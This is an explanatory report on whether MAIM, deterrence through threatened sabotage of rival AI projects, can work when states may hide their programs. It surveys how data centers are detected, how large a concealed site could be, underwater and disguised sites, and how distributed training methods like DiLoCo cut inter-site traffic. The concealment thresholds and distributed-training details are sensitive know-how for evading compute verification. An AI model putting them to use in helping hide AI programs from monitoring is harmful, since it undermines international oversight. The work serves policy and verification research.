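# How Hidden AI Programs Weaken Deterrence That Depends on Watching Rivals

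## What deterrence by sabotage requires states to know

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states hold back from racing to build superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the name MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

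In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development and wrote that its signatories should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules. David Abecassis recalled that proposal in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) and identified its key assumption, that there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can watch for and interrupt early enough to prevent what would come next.

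Outsiders would mostly be watching machinery. Developers train an AI model by having computers process huge quantities of data and adjust the numbers inside the model, called its weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model, to answer questions or write code, is a separate activity. Both take compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which companies keep by the thousand in data centers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The same chips can often do both jobs, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a data center is training models or running them.

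### Why a lead might invite sabotage

The argument for MAIM starts from what a state could do with a large lead in AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) imagined a state with sole access to AI scientists and engineers better than any human ones. That state could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and one such weapon, perhaps an effective missile defense, might neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. The danger depends on the size of the lead. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme.

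A small lead could grow, though, through what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the prospect of doing a decade of research in a year or a month. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month head start would equal five years of ordinary progress.

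Rivals would have reason to fear the project even if it went wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and puts everyone in danger, itself included, if it loses control. Promises of good behavior would not be enough to reassure rivals, because a state with overwhelming power could break them with little consequence. Delaney considered whether the United States might build a ban on overthrowing foreign governments into the AI itself, but thought the country might be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

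According to the argument, rivals have the means for sabotage as well as the motive. Developing frontier AI (the most capable models) requires expensive hardware in large buildings, and a powerful state could block the supply chain for that hardware. If leaders understand this, the reasoning goes, they will expect a bid for dominance to fail and will not make one.

Strategists distinguish two ways of producing that result. Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent that an action is unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the action will bring more harm than gain. MAIM works mainly by denial, because the racing state stands to lose the project itself, but it adds some punishment if the sabotage spreads to other targets. The racing state can use denial too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, pointed out that a state could protect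 its data centers so well that nobody would be confident an attack would succeed.

The premise about dominance is open to dispute. Delaney noted that a state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack on its arsenal would probably leave some warheads, potentially dozens, ready to launch. Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND went further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. If he is right, rivals have much less reason to attack. But governments act on what they believe about a rival's program, and Mazarr conceded that a state expecting a sudden advantage might still be tempted to make destabilizing moves.

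### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and his co-authors arranged the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a Cold War term for a series of steps of rising severity. The steps are espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical strikes on data centers, and wider hostilities that reach beyond AI. A state can use the lower rungs to communicate. By mildly disrupting a project, it warns the rival that a red line is near, meaning an activity that would provoke sabotage or attack, and leaves time to negotiate before anyone does something worse.

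Espionage is itself a step on the escalation ladder, and it also supplies the knowledge that every higher step depends on. States need to know more as they escalate, because spying on the wrong company only wastes some effort, but bombing the wrong building could start a needless war.

The middle rungs may also become unavailable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that a well-funded project will use so many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software that even a determined state cannot break in. If projects came to resist other forms of sabotage too, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. A watching state would then need enough evidence to justify a missile strike before it could act.

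### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, neither superpower could destroy the other's nuclear arsenal in one blow, so whoever struck first could expect a devastating second strike. Each side could tolerate the other's thousands of warheads and needed to respond only to a launch. Wildeford and Delaney listed the features that made a launch a suitable trigger: it is a clear line to cross, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who did it. AI development offers no such event, and under MAIM a state has to respond while the dangerous system is still a research project.

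*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear side of the contrast as a formula. Let $V$ be what a state gains from a successful first strike, $\pi$ the probability that the strike succeeds, $D$ the damage the state suffers if it fails, and $I$ a fixed cost of acting. Striking and waiting are equally attractive when

$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0,$$

which gives a threshold of

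$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

A prize smaller than $V^*$ is not worth a strike. With $I = 1$ and $D = 1{,}000$, the prize has to exceed 1,002 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 9,010 if the chance is 10%. A secure second strike pushes $\pi$ toward zero, which raises the threshold beyond any realistic prize.

In the same paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI that matches humans across most kinds of work), $D$ drops out of the threshold because a state that waits may still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives it no reason to hold back. MAIM can be understood as an attempt to put a penalty back into that calculation by making a state that races lose its project. The penalty applies only if a rival finds the project in time, whereas nuclear retaliation never required anyone to discover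 a secret laboratory.

Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which rested on the inability of either side to strike first with impunity. In line with that logic, his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem resilient enough to ride out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and MAD differ in structure, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They also ask less of MAIM than MAD delivered, because it has to hold only for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify.

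They call this preemption. Strategists usually keep that word for striking an enemy who is about to attack, and call an attack preventive when a state uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Most of what MAIM involves is preventive. The distinction affects what a state has to know, because a half-finished AI project does not provide the kind of evidence that an army massing at a border does.

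### Is MAIM a description or a recommendation?

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains two claims that readers have often treated as one. The first is that MAIM is already the default, because big AI projects are exposed to sabotage and rivals have reason to commit it. The second is that states should maintain this condition and make it safer, for instance by talking to each other about the escalation ladder and building data centers far from cities. Hendrycks and Schmidt made the first claim more cautiously in a TIME article that same month, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic and that they expected it to become the default.

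Delaney estimated the probability that the descriptive claim holds, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a probability of about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone, 60% that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgment, and multiplying them treats the three steps as largely independent, although Delaney observed that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. Still, the estimate shows that MAIM requires several steps to all happen, which can be unlikely even if each step is more likely than not.

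If MAIM already exists, states can see enough of each other's projects without anyone arranging it, but if it has to be maintained, they may have to keep their projects visible even after they become able to hide them. A commenter defending the proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's post took the second view. The commenter suggested that states might agree to concentrate their compute even when technology no longer forced them to, and that a state could threaten to sabotage any rival that began building a large data center underground.

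### Five things a watching state must know

Suppose state A begins a secret project in January that will reach an intelligence recursion at the start of December. The project uses 100,000 H100-equivalents in a single building. State B would stop it if it could, but it needs three months to prepare, so it has to decide by the start of September. B needs to know five things.

1. That the project exists. If B has no inkling of it, September passes like any other month and A finishes undisturbed.
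2. Where it is. Suppose a defector reveals the project but not the address, and A has sixty large data centers. B cannot pick one with any confidence, and an attack on all sixty would mean general war.
3. What it is for. B finds the building, but the chips inside could just as well be running a chatbot for A's citizens. B must either leave a dangerous project alone or risk attacking a harmless one.
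4. How far it has got. B knows the site and the aim, but cannot tell early trials from the last stage of the work. It may attack in the spring, over an effort that would have failed by itself, or begin its preparations in October and come too late.
5. How much time is left. In August B learns exactly how capable A's newest model is and judges, from the pace of past progress, that A needs another year. A needs four months. B puts off its preparations until winter.

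The fifth item depends on B as well as on A. Four months is enough warning for a state that can act in a week, but too little for one that needs six months.

A state watching a rival's AI work can miss a dangerous project (a false negative) or mistake harmless activity for one (a false positive). The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gave an example of each in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American spies might fail to detect that China had started using a powerful new model design. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

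Deterrence, unlike sabotage, also requires A to believe that B will know these things in time. Otherwise the threat will not affect A's decision to start. A also needs some confidence that B will recognize restraint. If B cannot tell an idle site from an active one, B may attack whether or not A races, and then A gains nothing by holding back.

### What the proposal assumes about visibility

Hendrycks and colleagues recognized that deterrence by sabotage depends on observability, or how well states can see one another's projects, and they were hopeful about it. They wrote that data centers for frontier AI are so large that they are "easily observed by satellite", which would let states learn that a project exists and where it is. Hendrycks and Khoja added that the buildings give off too much heat to be easily put underground.

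To learn the purpose and progress of a rival's AI program, a state needs information from inside it, and the proposal relies on espionage to get it. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that security at most AI laboratories in 2025 was remarkably lax, so any well-resourced state could obtain their information. They argued that spies could look for an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation on its own. In their view, this would clearly warrant disruption and could therefore serve as a red line. They also cited projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and respond. Critics dispute each of these assumptions, and Arnold doubts that observers could keep up with a sudden breakthrough.

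*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls MAIM "Threat of Sabotage", notes that the main AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists and criminals from getting their models, but little enough that rival states could still follow their progress and disrupt it. Delaney accordingly listed a decision not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might support, which would mean that a government deliberately left its most valuable technology partly exposed to reassure its rivals.

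Agreed inspections would be a less uncomfortable way for states to learn about rivals' projects. Hendrycks and colleagues took the 1992 Open Skies Treaty as a model, whose members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. They suggested that AI systems could later act as inspectors. According to Arnold, they expected AI-assisted verification to help mainly in the distant future, once AI development needs less compute or less concentration in a few places. Until such inspectors exist, the proposal depends on spies and satellites, and satellites are useful only while dangerous projects need buildings too big to hide.

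## Finding hidden data centers

A data center's size makes it hard to hide only if observers can tell it apart from the country's other large buildings. Governments keep their search methods secret, so most of what the public knows comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that maps AI data centers from open sources. Its record gives a rough minimum for what a state with spies and its own satellites could find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how small a site can get before each detection method stops working.

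### What satellite images show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a search usually starts with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database, and rarely with satellite images. When Epoch's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked over images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts sometimes find data centers by luck, as when they were examining a Meta data center in a New Albany business park and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

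Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The chips give off so much heat that cooling equipment extends outside the building, usually as rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators stand in a line along the walls, and a nearby substation connects the site to the grid. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show the fans, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and walls went up. Analysts can count the fans in commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel or finer.

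The fans give an estimate of size. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its dimensions and its fans. The analysts then calculate

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. A permit listing the flow of cooling water implied almost exactly the same figure. But Epoch's analysts once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They think about 80%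 of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Construction gives the earliest warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land after an official ceremony. The first building was running by June 2025, which the analysts inferred partly from the smears of color that turning fans leave in satellite images. A rival would have had about twenty months to notice the site before its first chips were working. By August 2026 it had reached 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody was trying to hide this site, though, and a secret project would be unlikely to hold an official ceremony.

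Some data centers lack the equipment that usually identifies them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans on the outside, but a building of this kind can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

Aircraft and drones can photograph a site from the side and resolve details a centimeter across. But they can photograph only its exterior, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to face much the same size limit as satellites. A state can also close its airspace to them.

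### Heat, electricity and paper trails

A thermal camera can show whether a finished building is in use. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, that distinguishes working chillers and transformers from idle ones. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, but AI chips would produce the same kind of image. SatVu gave no minimum detectable size, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat infrared and ordinary satellite images as a single method. In principle, thermal imaging fails when the heat is too spread out at the surface to detect or mixes with heat from other machinery.

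Electricity records can provide a separate check, because a data center's demand is high and flat around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. A utility would easily notice a 10 MW customer with this pattern but might not know what it was. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar demand, and so do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States alone. At 1 MW, large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses can also look similar, and at 0.1 MW millions of sites do. The method also requires the utility to share its records, which a rival's utility is unlikely to do, and it misses any site that generates its own power.

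Published permits can reveal a lot about a data center. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American developers normally need an air quality permit, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. In other countries, Epoch often finds nothing online. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites leave fewer public traces of every kind. A government that builds a secret site also controls what its permit offices release, so permits mainly reveal projects whose owners are not hiding them.

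Purchase records can reveal AI chips at a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records along with trade and corporate data to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought over about seven months.

The same kinds of records miss far larger quantities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations covered fewer than 300,000. The interval is wide largely because the share of smuggling that comes to light is uncertain. Epoch put it at anywhere from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia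 recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a gap suggests that chips moved, but it doesn't show where they are. Customs data also don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

### Human sources and intercepted communications

People who work on a project know details that images don't show. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center it was building in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the matter said the center would run models for users, with no current plans for training. A rival government would have learned the center's region, scale and intended use from the story before the chips were in place, but it would have had to decide whether to believe the report, since plans change and sources can be mistaken or lie.

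Human sources have no clear lower limit on the size of site they can reveal, but smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk. Tight secrecy and fear of punishment make human sources less effective at sites of any size.

Intercepted communications are of limited use against a single site. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data over the building's internal network, which an outside listener cannot pick up. The traffic that leaves the building, such as software updates and downloads of training data, is modest and irregular, and a network with no outside connection produces none. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how large a site could get before this method would detect it, because concealment can suppress the signal at any size. They consider only machine traffic, but engineers also make calls and send emails, and a large project has more engineers to listen to.

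Sensors on the ground can detect the vibration of a data center's compressors and fans, or the electromagnetic emissions of its equipment. They have to be close to the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspected site but not to search a whole country. Damping can also muffle the vibrations.

An observer can combine methods. If one method finds a site with probability $p_1$ and an independent one with probability $p_2$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

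$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If one method has a 70% chance of finding a hidden data center and another has a 60% chance, the two together would find it 88% of the time, assuming they fail for unrelated reasons. That assumption is reasonable when a private company is trying to avoid attention, but a government may control the utility, the permit office and the airspace, and then several methods can fail together.

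### Why small sites escape

Koopmanschap and Barten divided the enforcement of an international agreement to limit AI into three tasks. Inspectors have to prevent the data centers they monitor from breaking the rules, make sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and asked what happens to each task as the compute needed for a violation falls. It could fall a long way, because better training methods get the same results from less compute.

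The first two tasks remain fairly manageable. Inspectors at a monitored site can cut the power as a last resort, whether it holds a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the required lithography machines. Finding undeclared chips is the first task to fail, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings they could be mistaken for.

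| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000–30,000 |

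The counts come from a 2023 survey of the industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. Their 70% confidence interval was 335 to 1,325, which they thought was probably too low because their data missed many Chinese sites and many sites that companies run for their own use.

The cooling equipment of a 10 MW data center is conspicuous because the building can be small, with about 2,000 square meters being enough for the chips. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

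Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite detection reliable above about 10 MW, but the evidence for that number is thin. It comes from a program for recognizing data centers, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well under 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But Amazon's buildings without visible fans probably draw more than 10 MW, so a search that depends on cooling equipment may miss some larger sites.

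A state that finds every data center must also tell the secret ones from the ordinary ones. Suppose it is looking for one secret site, and its screening wrongly marks 5% of the ordinary data centers above 10 MW as suspicious. There are 335 to 1,325 of these in the world, so the state would get 17 to 66 false alarms for one true find. It would have to study each flagged site more closely by another method before acting on it.

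The 10 MW limit also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals a site, an observer cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They describe this range as very uncertain and think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

These results are more discouraging for deterrence by sabotage than for a treaty. Under an agreement that tracks every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. States that watch each other without an agreement have no inspectors or shared chip records, so they depend permanently on the weakest of the three controls. But a treaty could still require monitoring that is impossible to carry out. The strictest of the eight proposals would monitor clusters of 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth the size that satellites can reliably find.

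### Why a missing chip may not be a hidden one

An observer can count all the chips ever sold and see how many are unaccounted for, instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with Epoch's data. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It had located the sites that held about 15% of the total, so at first sight the other 85% of the world's AI compute seems to be missing.

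The 15% figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered only 13 sites, all in the United States, with 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025. By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located 5.2 million out of 20.2 million, or 26%. Its *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The share has tripled in thirteen months, largely because Epoch AI's analysts have looked at more places. In most cases, nobody had been concealing the chips they added.

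Much of the remaining gap also has ordinary explanations. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes a search deliberately limited to sites that mostly opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States. This excludes many smaller or older data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses sales figures and company disclosures, which identify who bought a chip but not which building it went to. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a Microsoft chip in a building that Epoch has not mapped counts toward the gap even though it is not secret. Some chips are still waiting to be installed, which can take months.

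Tracing a chip to an owner does not always show who is using it. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten could not assign to a particular company, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown ones. But smuggled chips had a lawful first buyer, so some now running in China are probably counted under another owner's name. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own checks found about 86,000 at the company's sites.

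Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though it may be too low, since the high end of Epoch's smuggling estimate is 1.6 million. But a hidden cluster would run into other limits long before reaching that size. Much of the reported black market consists of small deals, with resellers describing orders of 200 or 300 chips and one of 2,000. A million H100-equivalents in one place would also draw around 1,000 MW, a hundred times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a data center.

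### Underground, disguised and underwater sites

A state might try to hide its chips from cameras by putting them on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates what it would take to train a frontier model there with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw about 70 MW. Servers and network switches would bring the total to about 150 MW, and denser chips might raise it to 200 MW. Submarine cables already carry far more power than that, and seawater is an excellent coolant. With 2 MW in each sealed capsule, the project would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nobody has built an underwater data center on this scale. The second phase of Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drew 0.24 MW.

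Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a large AI cluster underwater. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. On land, a technician can reseat a connector or clean the dust off a fiber, but underwater the operator has to retrieve the whole capsule or install enough spare parts and connections for the system to work around each fault. Natick's servers failed at only about an eighth of the usual rate, perhaps because the capsule held dry nitrogen and no people. But a cleaner atmosphere does not fix faults in the optical links, which Teague and colleagues consider arguably the most severe reliability problem.

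An observer would have the best chance of detecting the project during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, whose hulls are the nearest equivalent to the capsules' pressure hulls, and their shipyards are well known. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Satellites can watch the yards, and radar images can show a ship even when its tracking transponder is off. An observer would miss this opportunity if the work finished before anyone was watching.

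Once the capsules are running at a depth of about 35 meters, neither ordinary nor radar images can show them. In most open coastal water, their heat would warm the surface by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C, although in very calm water the rise could be 0.7 °C or more. Electrical transformers give off a steady hum that an underwater microphone could pick up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. At that distance the microphone would probably be inside the other state's territorial waters, and ships' generators and offshore wind farms hum at the same frequencies. At this stage, an observer's best chance of finding the capsules is to look for maintenance vessels, which would keep returning to the same spot.

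Teague and colleagues conclude that a data center would be easier to hide on land than underwater. In a mine or an excavated cavern, technicians can reach the hardware. They think disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff look unremarkable there. Both kinds of site might be easier to detect than an underwater one once they are operating, but they expect the less visible construction to make up for this. This ranking is their judgment, since they analyzed only the underwater case in detail.

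It also doesn't answer Hendrycks and Khoja's objection that data centers give off too much heat to be easily put underground. A buried site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would still have to release about 150 MW of heat into air or water. Vibration sensors are also most useful against underground sites, but only if someone already has a reason to place them nearby.

### The 10 MW limit and today's frontier

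The largest AI data centers are far above any of these limits. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis has 1,246 MW of IT power, about 125 times the 10 MW limit, and computing power equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger has about one-eighteenth of the compute of Colossus 2 but is still at 17 times that limit. Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, and Microsoft plans to have 2,263 MW at its Wisconsin site by 2028.

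The limit is measured in power, however, so the amount of compute that fits under it depends on how efficient the chips are. A 10 MW site as efficient as Colossus 2 would hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents. One as efficient as Horinger, where Huawei uses its own less efficient chips, would hold fewer than 5,000, so a Chinese project that relied on such chips would be easier to find than an American one with the same compute. The amount of compute that fits under the limit is also rising. The record for compute has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that compute per megawatt at record-setting sites doubles about every 23 months.

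Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have good reason to claim that satellites can easily observe data centers for frontier AI, as long as a dangerous project needs a frontier site. Suppose a training run would occupy all of Colossus 2 for three months. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal, the same run would take almost four years. With 10,000, it would take about 37 years. Either delay would be too long for a state in a race. A frontier-sized project also takes a year or more to build, and passing satellites can observe the construction.

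Even so, no public case has really tested whether a government can hide a data center on this scale. Epoch's analysts mostly find sites whose owners have announced them, filed for permits or attracted press coverage. Their success shows that a large data center is easy to recognize and measure once someone knows roughly where to look. It is weaker evidence that a state could, without a tip, find a 150 MW site that a capable government had spent years disguising.

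Those who think a frontier project could be hidden in a small site have to assume large gains in efficiency. Developers would have to cut their compute needs by a factor of about 150 to fit the work of Colossus 2 into a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or by a factor of about 15 to fit it into 100,000. Reductions on that scale are conceivable. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3, one of the leading open models of 2024, would need only about 16 MW, so a modest gain in efficiency would bring a repeat of that run under the limit. But a secret project is dangerous to rivals because it might overtake the frontier, and frontier projects have been moving to bigger sites. A state that wanted frontier-scale compute without waiting for such gains could use a data center that everyone already knows about, or divide the work among many buildings, each too small to stand out.

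## Training spread across many sites

A state can hide a large AI project in many small buildings only if the chips in those buildings can train a single model together. In this approach, called distributed training, the sites exchange updates over a network. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods have cut the traffic by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Why training usually happens in one place

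At each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the text, and calculate a gradient. The gradient is a list with one number for every weight, showing which way to change that weight and how strongly. The chips then adjust all the weights slightly and move on to the next batch.

The simplest way to divide this work is data parallelism. Each group of chips keeps its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, so no group can begin the next step until the slowest has finished. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the usual connection speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth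 of the speed between servers.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen if developers ignored this difference. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and took about 235,000 steps to train. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, exchanging gradients would take eight days per step, so the whole run would take 5,000 years.

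### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each site take many steps alone before it exchanges anything. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All $M$ sites start with the same weights, $\theta$.
2. Each site trains its own copy for $H$ steps on its own share of the data. Site $m$ ends up with the weights $\theta_m$.
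3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the sites average these differences.
4. An outer update applies the average to the starting weights, as if it were one large gradient. Every site loads the result and begins the next round.

In symbols,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta, \Delta).$$

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one site moves it to 0.90 while another moves it to 0.94. The average drop is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer update uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds may end up below 0.92. With eight sites, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of fully synchronized training while communicating 500 times less.

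Training a model with a trillion weights this way is practical only if the sites exchange weights infrequently. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 2 terabytes, and sending it once over a 10-gigabit connection takes 1,600 seconds. If each step takes 10 seconds, a site that sent its weights after every step would spend more than 99% of its time waiting. With 500 steps between exchanges, it would compute for 5,000 seconds and then send for 1,600. A later version of the method, Streaming DiLoCo, lets the site keep training while it sends the weights in fragments, one after another.

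Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in its update and kept the rest to add to later updates. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. At that rate, an update for a trillion-weight model would shrink to 27 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in 22 seconds.

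The copies drift apart while they train alone, which can make the finished model less accurate. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same amount of text. With eight copies, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million weights and 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 10 billion weights.

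Epoch AI converted these results into compute and found that going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times the compute to match a single site. On the same curve, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much. These estimates may be too high for large models, since the penalty shrank as the models grew. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) used a newer version of the method with eight groups of chips and matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights. But neither team ran a controlled comparison above 10 billion weights.

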